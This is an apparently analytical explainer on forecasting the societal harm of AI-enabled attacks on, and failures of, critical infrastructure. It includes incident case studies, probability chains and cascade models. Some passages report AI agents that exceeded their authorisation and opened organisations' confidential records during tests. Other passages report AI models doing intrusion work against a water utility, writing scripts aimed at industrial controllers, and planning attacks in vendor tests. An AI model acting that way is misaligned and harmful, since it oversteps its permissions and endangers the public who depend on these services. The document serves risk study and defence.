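# Forecasting the societal effects of AI-enabled disruption of critical infrastructure

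## What is being forecast

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose loss quickly harms a whole society: electricity, water, communications, payments, transport and health care. Computers run most of the machinery behind these services. Attackers have begun to use AI against those computers, and operators have begun to build it into the services themselves. Forecasting here means estimating how likely an AI system is to help cause an outage, how many people would lose service and for how long, how many would die, and how much money would be lost. Break-ins at utilities are far more common than serious harm from them, so a forecast of break-ins is a poor guide to how much harm to expect.

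An attack can disrupt infrastructure without any known effect on the people it serves. On 25 November 2023, attackers reached a controller belonging to the Municipal Water Authority of Aliquippa, near Pittsburgh, Pennsylvania. It was in a remote booster station that serves two townships, Raccoon and Potter (SecureWorld, 2023). The attackers called themselves CyberAv3ngers, and US agencies later tied them to Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC). According to the security company Sophos, they reportedly shut down a pump on the townships' supply line, and the control panel showed a message beginning "You have been hacked". Crews switched to manual backup (Insurance Journal, 2023). Three days after the attack, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued an alert, *Exploitation of Unitronics PLCs used in Water and Wastewater Systems* (2023), which reported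 no known risk to the drinking water or its supply.

The device was a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that reads sensors and switches equipment on and off. According to CISA, PLCs in waterworks start and stop the pumps that fill tanks, control the flow of treatment chemicals and raise alarms. They are part of operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment such as pumps, valves and breakers, as distinct from the office network that carries email and billing. The Aliquippa controller could be reached from the internet and, CISA judged, probably had a weak password. The agency's first advice to other utilities was to make sure they were not still using the default password, "1111".

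Here, "attack" can mean access, damage, a functional effect or a societal effect. Access means that somebody can log in to a system or send it commands. Damage means that they have broken or altered something. *IRGC-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit PLCs in Multiple Sectors* (2023), an advisory by the FBI, CISA and five other agencies that was updated in December 2024, describes damage of this kind. The IRGC-affiliated group erased the programs on controllers across the United States, loaded empty ones in their place and renamed the devices so that their owners could not easily connect to them. The agencies counted at least 75 compromised devices, including at least 34 in water and wastewater systems. A functional effect is a loss of service that users experience. Societal effects are the resulting costs, illness and deaths, and changes in how people, markets and governments behave.

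Any of these can occur without the next. According to the industrial security firm Dragos, attackers stayed inside the network of the Littleton Electric Light and Water Departments in Massachusetts for more than 300 days, collecting data on its control systems. But the utility had separated its operational technology from the rest of the network, and according to MITRE's *Dark Reading* summary, that separation held. In Muleshoe, Texas, intruders made a water tank overflow for 30 to 45 minutes in January 2024, a physical effect that need not interrupt anyone's water supply. The newsletter writer Hammer, who compiled that case from official documents, also describes the reverse at Colonial Pipeline in 2021, where attackers hit the business systems and the company shut the fuel line as a precaution. The Aliquippa incident had no known functional effect, but it had a societal one, since agencies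 from four countries ended up writing the advisory.

Within days of the Aliquippa attack, a pro-Iran group struck a small water scheme in Erris, a rural district in County Mayo, Ireland, again through a controller it objected to because it was Israeli-made. About 160 households had no water over two days, according to The Record's *Two-day water outage in remote Irish region caused by pro-Iran hackers*. A notice from the water sector's information-sharing body, WaterISAC's *Irish Utility Experiences Water Disruption* (2023), gave the number as 180 homeowners and warned that the details were unverified. Someone who had forecast only that hackers would break into a water utility's controller would have been right about both places, but could not have told from that forecast which one would lose water.

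### Three ways in which an AI system can be the cause

In the agencies' account, the CyberAv3ngers got in through weak passwords, with no mention of AI. A disruption is AI-enabled when an AI system plays a substantial part in causing a loss of service, which can happen in three ways.

People can use AI systems to attack critical infrastructure. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes an intruder who used commercial AI models for much of the technical work of breaking into a Mexican water utility's office network, though Dragos found no evidence that the intruder got into the operational technology. *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026) reports that US agencies warned in August 2026 of AI-generated scripts aimed at industrial controllers.

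An AI agent, a system that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks, can also act outside its instructions when nobody intends an attack. India's computer emergency team, CERT-In, has described agents that exceeded their authorisation during research and evaluation and opened confidential business records. According to Business Standard's *How AI-assisted cyberattacks threaten critical infrastructure*, the organisations concerned had not noticed until the AI providers told them. Such events are hard to count because victims cannot report the ones they do not detect.

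Finally, an AI system that runs part of a service can go wrong without anyone attacking it. Gartner (2026), a business research company, predicts that a misconfigured AI system will shut down national critical infrastructure in a G20 country by 2028. The prediction concerns AI in "cyber-physical systems", Gartner's umbrella term for operational technology and other engineered systems that sense and act on the physical world.

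Other reports group these risks differently. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) treats malicious use as one category and puts both unreliable behaviour and loss of control under malfunctions. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) singles out agents that act against the infrastructure they operate in. Separating overstepping agents from faulty controllers helps forecasting because the evidence for each comes from different sources. The frequency of misuse depends on how many people want to attack and how well utilities defend themselves. Unauthorised action depends on how many agents are running and what permissions they hold. For faults, the main indicator is how many operators let AI control equipment without a working manual override. A rise in AI-assisted break-ins is therefore little reason to raise a forecast about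 faults, such as Gartner's.

It can also be hard to decide afterwards whether AI caused a disruption. In mid-November 2026 a run of outages struck the United States: Microsoft services failed for about a day, the aviation regulator halted flights nationwide for hours, and bank customers had trouble with transactions. The head of the security company Palo Alto Networks wrote that the week's events were "not a coincidence". Skinner's (2026) *What a doomsday cyberattack could look like* reports that officials found no evidence that the incidents were connected or malicious, and that they blamed the halt in flights on an upgrade to ageing equipment. The Cato Institute's *Why We Shouldn’t Rush to Blame AI for All Those Recent Outages* attributes the problems at the banks and the National Security Agency to rushed patches for software flaws that AI had discovered. The NSA itself cited scheduled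 maintenance, which may or may not refer to the patching.

Suppose Cato is right that AI found the flaw, people hurried the repair, and the repair stopped the service. This is not AI-enabled disruption by the definition above, since nobody misused the AI system and it neither overstepped nor malfunctioned. But two reasonable judges could have given opposite answers to the question "Will AI cause a banking outage in 2026?", so a usable forecast has to specify beforehand what counts as AI causing an outage.

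### The chain from access to counted harm

Several separate events must follow an AI system's first contact with a control system before that contact leads to deaths or financial losses, and any of these events can fail to happen.

| Link | What happens | What a forecaster could estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Access | An attacker, an agent or a faulty AI system can send commands to operational technology | Number of utilities reached in a year |
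| Loss of service | Users go without power, water or another service | Customers affected, and for how many hours |
| Spread | Services that depend on the failed one fail as well | Number of further services that stop |
| Delay | Stocks, back-up supplies and manual work hold off the effect | Hours or days until users notice |
| Markets | Payments fail, prices move, lenders hold back | Share of payments that fail; size of a price move |
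| Public | People hoard, travel, stay at home or help one another | Change in purchases, travel or emergency calls |
| Government | Officials and operators shut systems down, ration or retaliate | Probability and length of an emergency order |
| Counted harm | Statisticians and insurers add up the losses | Money lost; deaths above the expected number |

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue for this kind of decomposition in a more extreme setting, human extinction. They argue that an initiating failure, its spread, the failure of a safeguard and the loss of any chance to recover each need a separate explanation, and that evidence for one step is not evidence for the whole path. The same reasoning applies to infrastructure disruptions such as blackouts. For example, proof that an AI model can reach a water utility's controls supports the access link but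 none of the other seven.

The arithmetic shows how much this matters. A probability is a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly a forecaster expects an event, so that of all the events to which a good forecaster gives 0.1, about one in ten happens. A conditional forecast is the probability of one event on the assumption that another has already happened. For the first three links, with the vertical bar read as "given":

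P(access, loss and spread) = P(access) × P(loss | access) × P(spread | access and loss)

With invented probabilities of 0.5 for access and 0.1 and 0.05 for the other two steps, the product is 0.0025, or one chance in 400. People tend to overlook this multiplication in a vivid story because each step seems to lead naturally to the next.

The conditional probabilities in the chain depend on the kind of attacker. Sophos judged that the campaign that reached Aliquippa was probably opportunistic, with the attackers taking whatever controllers they found open. The share of those break-ins that stopped a service is a fair guide to the next opportunistic campaign, but it would probably be too low for a state that had picked its targets for the harm they could do and had spent a year preparing. Some cases also skip steps in the chain. A faulty AI controller already has access, and Colonial Pipeline's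 customers lost service without any attacker touching the pumps. Sienicki and Sienicki note that some steps may happen together and that a path may begin at a later stage. To estimate the total probability of a blackout, a forecaster must therefore work out each route separately and combine them without double-counting events that fit two routes.

### From a vague claim to a checkable one

No event can refute the claim that "AI could take down the grid". "Could" allows for any outcome, "take down" might mean one substation for a minute or half a continent for a month, and the claim has no deadline. Much public writing makes claims of this kind. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a newsletter, opened its February issue on AI-enabled attacks with the prospect of one strong enough to "black out cities", but gave no number of cities, duration or year. That may be good enough as a warning,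 but it can't be scored as a forecast.

Gartner's prediction is better because it includes a date, a kind of place and a cause. But its headline sentence doesn't specify the size or duration of the shutdown, so an hour's failure of one regional network might or might not count as shutting down "national critical infrastructure". It also uses "will" where it should give a probability. If 2028 passes without such an event, readers will not know whether Gartner thought it nearly certain or only more likely than not.

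*Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, a study of one scenario by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, is strongest on the size and duration of the disruption. It examines what it would take for an AI-enabled attack on the US grid to do $100 billion of economic damage, and estimates a blackout of around 100 million people for roughly a week. That is about 10,000 times the disruption caused by any recorded cyberattack on a grid. A rough calculation supports this. Hammer puts the Ukrainian blackouts of 2015 and 2016, in which Russian operators opened breakers remotely, at about 230,000 customers for up to six hours, or at most 1.4 million customer-hours. A blackout of 100 million people for a week comes to 16.8 billion person-hours, some 12,000 times as much. The ratio in people is somewhat lower, because one customer is often a whole household. The scenario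 defines the event to be forecast, but a forecast would also need a date and a probability.

To be checkable, a claim must specify the link in the chain, a size, a duration, a date and who will judge the outcome. An example is the claim that between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2028, a cyberattack in which an AI system did a substantial part of the technical work will leave at least one million US electricity customers without power for at least 24 hours, according to a published finding by CISA or the Department of Energy. The forecaster then gives the claim a probability. Such an event would be about 17 times the size of the Ukrainian blackouts as Hammer gives them and roughly one 700th of GovAI's scenario, yet all three would fit the phrase "take down the grid". If the claim didn't specify the link, a break-in like Aliquippa's could count as success, and if it didn't specify the size,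 so could a disruption to 160 households in Mayo. A named judge is needed because attackers sometimes exaggerate. The FBI and its partners found that several attacks the CyberAv3ngers claimed in Israel had never happened.

Forecasters usually start with a base rate, which is how often similar events have happened in the past. Hammer finds no record of a cyberattack causing a US blackout. That supports a low probability, but not zero, because the record is short and attackers' tools are changing. A base rate also helps forecasters avoid overreacting to recent events. MeriTalk's *CISA Official* (2026) reports that after the outages of November 2026, CISA official Rob Karas had his team compare that week with the previous 52 and said the number of outages was up only "a little bit". But this comparison counted outages without weighing their size, and Karas acknowledged that the Microsoft failure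 and the halt in flights were big events. To estimate the probability of another nationwide ground stop, a forecaster would need to count past ground stops rather than all outages.

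## From an AI system's access to a loss of service

The expected number of AI-enabled disruptions in a year is the number of times an attacker, an agent or a faulty AI system gains access to operational technology, multiplied by the share of those cases in which users lose service. Most of the evidence from 2026 concerns the first number. AI tools have made industrial equipment easier to find, reach and understand, but stopping a service also depends on things that AI has changed much less.

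### What AI changes and what it leaves in place

A shortage of specialists used to limit attacks on industrial systems. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls for advanced AI, treats skilled labour as the main constraint on the number of cyberattacks of all kinds and argues that AI is removing it. In *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities*, Sabin (2026) reports similar views from people who defend utilities. Markus Mueller of the security firm Nozomi Networks said that attackers might once have had to obtain an industrial device, or work through its technical manuals, before they could target it. Attackers mostly exploit old weaknesses, and AI has cut the time and expertise needed to do so.

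The break-in at the Mexican water utility illustrates how AI can speed up an attack. The intruder had not set out to reach industrial equipment. Within hours of the intruder entering the office network, Anthropic's Claude, one of two commercial models in use, had identified a server connected to the utility's control systems and rated it an important target. Dragos estimates that AI also cut the time needed to write attack tools from days or weeks to hours. Defenders therefore have less time between a break-in to the office network and an attempt on the industrial equipment. More utilities are also at risk, because an intruder who came for data can end up reaching the control systems.

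If a controller stops, the effect on a town's water depends on how full the tanks are, whether other pumps can take over and how soon staff notice. A manufacturer's manual contains none of this, so identifying a controller as important is not enough to predict what will happen if it stops. Dragos concluded that current models give attackers no new capabilities specific to industrial systems.

Many plants also have safety systems, which halt equipment when a pressure or temperature leaves its permitted range. These systems protect people and machines, but sometimes they do so by stopping the service, as when a turbine shuts down to avoid damage and stops generating power. Attackers can also interfere with these systems. According to The Hacker News' *Coordinated Cyberattack Targets 30+ Minnesota Water Systems as One Plant Goes Offline* (2026), investigators saw Iranian-affiliated attackers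 disable shutdown and alarm functions during a campaign.

If AI brings in less skilled attackers, the number of disruptions can rise while the share of break-ins that stop a service falls. In an invented example, skilled attackers break into 100 control systems a year and stop a service in 5 of them. AI then enables newcomers to break into another 200, and they stop a service in 2. There are now 7 disruptions from 300 break-ins, a rate of 2.3 per cent instead of 5. A forecaster who applied the old rate to the new number of break-ins would expect 15 disruptions, more than twice the actual number. Someone who watched only the rate might conclude that utilities had become safer, although disruptions had risen by 40 per cent.

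### The incidents of 2026

| Case | AI's role | Service that users lost | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexican water utility, January | Did much of the technical work | None known | – |
| Small British generator, July | None reported | None; the grid covered the loss | Four days' stoppage, as reported |
| Minnesota water systems, July | None reported | Treatment at one plant | Nearly two hours |
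| Siemens controllers in the US, August warning | Wrote attack scripts | None reported | – |
| French supermarkets, October | None confirmed | Refrigeration in about 700 stores | About six hours; restocking took longer |
| AI agents during tests | Exceeded their authorisation | None known | – |

No row in the table has both a confirmed AI role and a confirmed loss of service. This may be partly because evidence of AI use is hard to get. In the Mexican case, the security company Gambit recovered the intruder's own working materials, and Dragos analysed more than 350 files from them, mostly scripts that AI had written. Few victims are likely to have access to such material. "None reported" in the table means that nobody has published evidence of AI use, but AI may still have played a part in some of those attacks.

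The Mexican utility serves the Monterrey metropolitan area, and the break-in was part of a wider campaign against government organisations between December 2025 and February 2026. The AI tools helped to steal data from several office systems at once, but Claude's attempts to move from those systems towards the control systems failed. For a forecaster, the case is evidence that AI makes access to office systems faster and broader, but it is also one case of failure at the step that matters for water supply.

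In the Siemens case, too, attackers used AI without any known loss of service. *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, 2026), the August warning about AI-generated scripts, concerns a widely used family of controllers. The agencies judged that AI "dramatically" reduces the expertise and time attackers need to write such scripts. The most heavily targeted sectors include energy, water, chemicals and food. The agencies judged that the attackers were probably exploring these sites and building up the ability to disrupt them later. The warning lists equipment damage, safety incidents and lost production as possible consequences, but describes no case in which they occurred.

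It is unclear how far this activity overlaps with the attacks on American water systems that summer. Sabin links the AI-generated script to a kind of device that played a key role in those attacks, which makes AI's involvement plausible. But the agencies did not identify the hackers, and Khaleej Times' *US warns Siemens devices can be hacked* (2026) reports that federal officials did not formally link Iran to the attacks on local water systems. Minnesota officials had not disclosed which products the attackers hit there. A forecaster can reasonably hypothesize that AI played a role in the water attacks, but it would be a mistake to count them as AI-enabled disruptions.

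Minnesota provides the best evidence of how often an attack on a control system stops a service. On 26 and 27 July, attackers hit the operational technology of more than 30 community water systems in the state. WaterWorld's *Multiple Minnesota water utilities investigate coordinated cyberattack*, which dates the event to 13 July, reports that the treatment plant in Braham, a small city, went offline for nearly two hours without physical damage. Plymouth lost communication with two water towers and several wastewater pumping stations, and staff ran them by hand. South St. Paul and Maple Plain also kept their services running after the attack affected their automatic controls.

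One plant stoppage is publicly known among the 30 or so systems, which is about 3 per cent. That figure is a minimum, because the state was still working out how many systems had suffered operational disruption. It is debatable whether Braham's residents lost a service. The Hacker News reports that the city asked them to use as little water as possible until treatment resumed, but Help Net Security's *Coordinated cyberattack hits more than 30 Minnesota water utilities* (2026) reports that no Minnesota city was asking residents to change how they use drinking water. The reports may differ because the state's statement of 28 July concerned *active* requests, and Braham's had probably lapsed by then.

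The attacks in Minnesota were part of a wider wave. The Brussels Times' *Iranian hackers shut down British power plant* reports that the wave affected 12 states and mentions flooding and problems with water pressure. Sabin reports that officials in some towns told residents to boil their water as a precaution. A household under a boil-water notice still has running water but has lost part of the service, namely water that is safe to drink untreated. Forecasters who counted only households without running water would miss what seems to have been the most common harm from the attacks.

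The same month, an attack in Britain stopped a generator without cutting off any customers. Envirotec's *Iran-linked cyber attack reportedly shuts UK energy generator for four days* (2026) cites the Telegraph newspaper for both the four-day stoppage and the Iranian link. The energy minister, Michael Shanks, confirmed only that a cyber incident had affected a small generator. He called it "tiny" and said that nobody had lost power. The grid's other power stations made up for the lost output. The Irish Times' *Iran-linked hackers accused of cyberattack that shut down British power plant* (2026) adds that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had apparently received no reports of outages from regulated power-station operators. That would be consistent with a plant too small to be regulated, in which case a count based on regulated operators would miss the incident. The reports do not establish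 whether the attackers stopped the generator or the operator shut it down as a precaution. Mueller noted that the type of plant and the devices involved were also unknown.

The October attack on French supermarkets did the most visible damage. Attackers changed the settings of internet-connected refrigeration systems on the night of 11 to 12 October, and the units warmed up. Khaleej Times' *French supermarkets suffer refrigerator shutdown after 'unprecedented' cyberattack* (2026), an AFP report, says Paris prosecutors were investigating both food losses and fires. The owner of the Intermarché chain said temperatures had reached 50°C for six hours, according to Newsbeast's *Χάκερς έκαναν τα ψυγεία σουπερμάρκετ να «βράζουν» στους 50°C*, a Greek news report. Nobody in either account attributes any part of the attack to AI, and nobody had claimed responsibility by 22 October.

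The count of affected stores rose as the chains checked their equipment. Intermarché's owner first confirmed problems at about 150 shops, according to Centrum.cz's Czech report *Hackeři zaútočili na supermarkety. Místo krádeže peněz zničili potraviny za miliony*. Martin (2026), in *Cyberattack disrupts refrigeration at hundreds of French supermarkets*, reported an early count of about 300 for that group and fewer than 100 for Coopérative U. The Business Times' *French supermarket hack exposes cyber vulnerabilities in retail* put the total across all chains at 700. But Carrefour lost refrigeration at only 80 of its roughly 6,000 shops, so most of its customers could shop as usual.

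How long the attack's effects lasted depends on whether one measures the refrigeration outage or the time needed to restock. At one Intermarché in Normandy, the refrigeration was running again later the same day, but the manager expected to need nearly a week to replace the stock. He had thrown out €3,000 worth of food. If his shop were typical, the 700 stores would have lost about €2.1 million of stock in total. Intermarché's head estimated the total damage at tens of millions of euros, including repairs, lost trade and new deliveries, so either the Normandy shop lost less than most or spoiled food was a small part of the total.

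The last row of the table covers incidents that India's computer emergency team described, in which AI agents entered outside organisations' systems during tests. This access could have led to a loss of service if one of those systems had controlled a pump. No public service failed in the incidents as described. The incidents are too few, and too far removed from industrial equipment, to support an estimate of how often an agent that enters outside systems would cause an outage.

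### Planning an attack and achieving an effect

Researchers can test some of an attacker's skills without waiting for an attack. *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) describes tests, published by the cybersecurity company Frenos in October 2026, of whether AI models can plan attacks on industrial systems. As a security vendor, Frenos has a commercial interest in operators taking the threat seriously. It ran nearly 17,000 tests on 10 models, including 2,520 attempts to build a complete attack plan. The models received information about potential targets and had to assemble the steps towards a set objective.

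Three of the 10 models produced a successful plan in roughly 90 per cent of attempts, but three others that Frenos counted as frontier models, meaning among the most capable, managed only 17.9 to 31.9 per cent. Among open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, the best from outside the US succeeded in 36.2 per cent of attempts and the best American one in 5.2 per cent. Since Frenos withheld the models' names, outsiders cannot check whether the gaps reflect differences in ability or in willingness to help, because refusal and failure both result in no plan. The distinction matters to forecasters because a lack of ability usually disappears with the next generation of models, whereas a refusal lasts for as long as the developer maintains it and users fail to get round it.

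The 90 per cent figure is the success rate for writing a plan, and it may be higher or lower than real attackers would achieve. A real attacker would have to collect the target information that Frenos supplied, and some of it would be missing or out of date. But Frenos's co-founder Harry Thomas said that the researchers had guided the models with a relatively simple set-up, and that a better one could have improved the results. Sabin's report does not explain how Frenos decided that a plan was successful, so it is unclear how many of the plans would have worked at an operating plant.

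To get from a plan to an effect, someone must carry out the plan, the equipment must respond as expected and the operators must fail to make up for it:

P(loss of service) = P(sound plan) × P(execution | sound plan) × P(users lose service | execution)

With invented values of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, the result is 0.009, or just under 1 in 100. If the model raised the attacker's chance of a sound plan from 0.3 to 0.9, it tripled the overall probability from 0.003. If the attacker was a state agency whose own engineers already gave it a 0.9 chance, the model added nothing. The same test result therefore justifies a larger change in a forecast about criminals or activists than in one about the best-equipped states.

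The formula also omits outages that attackers cause without a sound plan. Industrial equipment can react badly to unexpected commands, and Sabin notes that even an unsuccessful attempt could disrupt essential operations. An inexperienced attacker with AI-written tools might accidentally stop a pump while trying to do something else. An increase in clumsy attempts could therefore cause more small outages even if AI never got better at planning. Such accidents are unlikely to cause a very large disruption, since a national blackout requires many failures to occur together and persist.

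### What a $100 billion blackout would take

In GovAI's $100 billion scenario, around 100 million people lose power for roughly a week, a blackout four orders of magnitude beyond any recorded cyberattack on a grid. The cost works out to about $143 per person per day, a rough rate that helps in comparing other scenarios.

The Cabinet Office's *Cyber attack*, part of the British government's register of national risks, describes how power might be restored after an attack on the electricity system. Small pockets of consumers would get intermittent power within a few hours, a significant share of demand would be back within a few days, and full restoration could take up to seven days. Many people would therefore have power again well before the end of the week, whereas reaching GovAI's figure would require something like 100 million people to be without it for most of that time. *Cyber attack*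 adds that restoring critical services could take several months if the attack does serious damage.

GovAI examined two ways of causing a blackout that long. Attackers could physically damage critical grid equipment, and power might stay off until crews had repaired or replaced it. Or they could set off a cascading blackout, in which the failure of some parts of the grid brings down others, and then sustain it while operators tried to restore power. The main constraint appears to be operational capacity, the ability to coordinate many different skills in attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets. The study found no single, narrow technical skill whose appearance in an AI model would signal that either attack had become feasible.

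In 2026, attackers hit more than 30 water systems in Minnesota within two days and refrigeration in 700 French shops in one night. In both cases they seem to have repeated much the same attack against similar targets, which takes little coordination. Minnesota's investigators found similarities in how the attackers had gained access, and in the French case the attackers used a common type of refrigeration controller. A long national blackout would require attackers to handle different equipment at different companies and to keep going while thousands of engineers worked against them. Kevin Mandia, founder of the security firm Mandiant, told Axios' *The Big One* (2026) that a major attack would probably strike one sector, such as utilities or health care, rather than all of them at once.

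Coordination is hard to forecast because small changes in the attacker's task can greatly change the odds of success. Suppose an attacker must disable 50 targets, and each attempt succeeds with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others. An attacker who tries exactly 50 targets has about a 0.5 per cent chance of success (0.9 to the power of 50). If the attacker tries 60 and still needs only 50 to fail, the chance rises to about 97 per cent. An old policy memo from the Council on Foreign Relations cites a scenario by the insurance market Lloyd's in which attackers had to take down only 10 per cent of the generators they targeted to cause a widespread blackout.

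The attempts would not actually be independent, because one alarm might warn every other utility, or one shared flaw might give access to all of them. The example still shows what to watch for, which is whether AI agents can prepare and run attacks on many dissimilar targets in parallel, with attempts to spare. If they could, they would supply the capacity that GovAI says is scarce and limits attacks. Neither the Mexican break-in nor the Frenos tests come close to demonstrating this.

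GovAI argues that an AI system able to help low-skilled attackers carry out a $100 billion attack would probably pose more serious dangers in other fields, so the grid would not be the first worry. The most capable states may already be able to carry out such an attack, but they hold back at least partly because they fear retaliation or escalation. Making attacks easier would not remove that fear. According to the CFR memo, the grid's defences are poor and unlikely to stop a determined and capable adversary. If that is right, such attacks have not happened so far mainly because capable states have held back, and less because the grid is secure.

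GovAI limits its claim about restraint to periods outside active conflict, and the suspected Iranian attacks of 2026 came during a war. A forecast for a large grid attack should therefore combine the probability of war with a state capable of one and the probability of an attack given such a war. The second probability may be far higher than a single base rate taken from mostly peaceful years.

GovAI concludes that the $100 billion scenario is a poor trigger for costly safeguards designed around it, but is still useful for thinking about smaller attacks. Attacks causing $10 billion in losses appear qualitatively easier to carry out and may be better thresholds for deciding when an AI model needs stronger precautions. At $143 per person per day, $10 billion corresponds to a blackout of 10 million people for a week, or of 100 million for about 17 hours. The shorter blackout would end within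 a day, so the attackers would hardly have to counter efforts to restore power. The cost per person is unlikely to be constant, since food spoils and batteries run down as an outage lengthens, so these figures only indicate scale.

A smaller attack may also attract less retaliation. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) includes a scenario in which a leading cyber power prepares to black out part of the US grid during a future crisis. The attacker wants to cause billions of dollars in direct losses without provoking unequivocal retaliation. It targets a multi-state utility with 7 to 9 million customers, about 1 million of whom lose power.

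With about 2.5 people per customer, a blackout of that size would cost roughly $360 million a day at GovAI's implied rate. The total would pass $1 billion on the third day and reach $10 billion after about four weeks. So even the lower threshold is well above the losses this model predicts a top-tier attacker would try to cause in one operation, unless damaged equipment kept the power off for weeks or the failure spread to other services.

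## How failure spreads from one service to another

In a cascading failure, one service fails and causes another that depends on it to fail, as when a power cut stops the pumps at a waterworks. Several services can also fail together because they share a component or a weakness, which is called a common-mode failure. The attack on French supermarkets caused a common-mode failure, since the stores shared a type of refrigeration controller and no store's failure caused another's.

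*Time-based critical infrastructure dependency analysis for large-scale and cross-sectoral failures* (Stergiopoulos, Kotzanikolaou and colleagues, 2016) also describes escalating failures, in which one breakdown worsens another that began independently. For example, a telephone outage might slow the crews repairing a power line. In a cascade, operators may have time to protect the second service after the first one fails, but they usually don't in a common-mode failure.

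### The arithmetic of cascades and shared components

Let m be the average number of further failures that each failure directly causes. The first failure causes m others on average, those cause m² more, and so on. As long as m is below 1, the expected total, including the first failure, is

1 + m + m² + m³ + … = 1/(1 − m)

If each failure causes an average of m others, a single failure leads to an average total, counting the first, of about 1.4 failures when m is 0.3 and 5 when m is 0.8. If m is 1 or more, the calculated total has no limit, and a cascade may continue until few services are left to fail.

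Cascades vary widely in size around the average. Suppose the number of further failures that each failure directly causes follows a Poisson distribution, the standard description of independent random events, with mean m. At m = 0.8, about 45 per cent of first failures cause nothing further, yet about one in eight leads to a total of ten or more failures. At m = 0.3, about one in 1,700 does. Raising m from 0.3 to 0.8 therefore makes the average cascade 3.5 times as large, but makes a cascade of ten or more failures about 200 times as likely. A forecaster who slightly underestimates m may badly underestimate the chance of a large cascade, even if the forecast is roughly right for ordinary incidents.

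In practice, m also changes during an event. Dobson's *Analysis of Cascading Infrastructure Failures* describes cascades in which each failure weakens the system and makes further failures more likely. An electricity grid might have an m well below 1 on a quiet day and above 1 once several lines are out of service.

The risk of a common-mode failure depends mainly on how likely the shared component is to fail. If three independent services each have a 1 per cent chance of failing in a given year, the probability that all three fail that year is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. If they also share a component whose failure takes down all three, and that component has a 0.1 per cent chance of failing that year, the probability rises about a thousandfold, to just over one in a thousand.

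Each operator would hardly notice the difference, because its yearly failure probability rises only from 1 per cent to about 1.1 per cent. Halving the probability of failure from other causes would make each service much more reliable but leave the risk of a joint failure almost unchanged. Past records would probably not reveal that risk, because even with the shared component in place, there is a 98 per cent chance that 20 years of records would contain no joint failure caused by it. Forecasters therefore need to find out what the services share, because waiting for examples of common-mode failure would take too long.

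### Why interdependent networks can collapse suddenly

Power stations need communications equipment to control them, and that equipment needs power. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) models this mutual dependence mathematically, using two networks. These could be, for example, power stations joined by power lines and computers joined by data links. Each station and its paired computer depend on each other.

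The model begins with the random failure of some stations and their partner computers. The losses break the power network into fragments, and the model assumes that only stations in the largest connected cluster still work. The others shut down and take their computers with them. This breaks up the computer network, where again only the largest cluster survives. The computers outside it fail, which shuts down more stations. The process repeats until no more nodes fail. A later paper with the same title, *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010), gives an example in which the failure of a single station blacks out more than half the system.

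If nodes are linked at random, a single large network keeps a working cluster as long as more than 1/k of its nodes survive the initial failure, where k is the average number of links per node. For two interdependent networks, the threshold is about 2.46/k. The table applies the equations of Buldyrev and colleagues to very large networks with k = 4.

| Nodes that fail at the start | Still working in a single network | Still working in each of two interdependent networks |
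|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87% | 84% |
| 30% | 65% | 56% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 39% | 54% | 0% |
| 50% | 40% | 0% |
| 75% | 0% | 0% |

Raising the initial damage from 38 to 39 per cent destroys everything still working in the interdependent networks but barely changes the single network. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020), a review, describes the same contrast between gradual breakdown in isolated networks and abrupt collapse in interdependent ones. If real infrastructure behaved like this, a forecaster could not extrapolate from small failures to large ones, because the system would look healthy until just before it collapsed.

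In the interdependent model, hubs, the few nodes with very many links, make networks more fragile because a hub may depend on a poorly connected partner that is easily cut off. In a single network, hubs increase robustness against random failures, which are unlikely to hit them because they are few. The model's result follows partly from pairing the nodes at random, so an operator that gave its most important stations the best communications would weaken the effect.

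Several of the model's other assumptions don't hold for real networks. Buldyrev and colleagues show that the threshold is sharp only in very large networks and blurs in smaller ones. With 100 nodes that each fail independently with a probability of 0.39, the share that actually fails has a standard deviation of about five percentage points, so the same threat might leave one system running and destroy another. The model also leaves out operators, repairs and back-up supplies, and it treats any node outside the largest cluster as useless, although a section of grid with enough generation of its own can sometimes keep running alone.

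A telecommunications failure in Rome in 2004 shows how much the assumption of total dependence matters. In the model, a power station fails as soon as it loses its communications. In Rome, according to Stergiopoulos and colleagues, a broken pipe flooded a major exchange, the main power supply failed and water kept the back-up generators from starting. Fiumicino airport closed check-in and baggage services, and banks and post offices suffered delays. The city's power distributor lost remote monitoring and control of its network, but Stergiopoulos and colleagues do not list a blackout among the effects.

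These simplifications mostly make the model too pessimistic, but leaving out electrical flows can make it too optimistic. When a real power line fails, its load shifts to other lines and may overload them, even if every station is still connected. The 39 per cent threshold is therefore not an estimate of how much damage a national grid can take. The model is better evidence for the weaker claim that strong mutual dependence can produce a sudden collapse. Finding out how often real services depend on each other that strongly would require data on those services.

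### How often and how far real cascades go

A Dutch research group began studying how failures spread between services by using news reports. *Empirical findings on European critical infrastructure dependencies* (Luiijf, Nieuwenhuijs and colleagues, 2010) used a database that held more than 4,500 serious disruptions from around the world by June 2009. *The State and the Threat of Cascading Failure Across Critical Infrastructures* (van Eeten, Nieuwenhuijs and colleagues, 2011) found that cascades were not rare, but that most were stopped quickly. Failures spread along a few one-way paths, mainly from energy and telecommunications to the services that use them.

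The main evidence against applying the interdependent-network model to ordinary incidents is that failures tend to spread one way. In that model, sudden collapse requires failures to travel back and forth between networks. If a power cut stops trains and shops, but their failure does no further damage to the grid, the disruption can reach many services without making itself worse.

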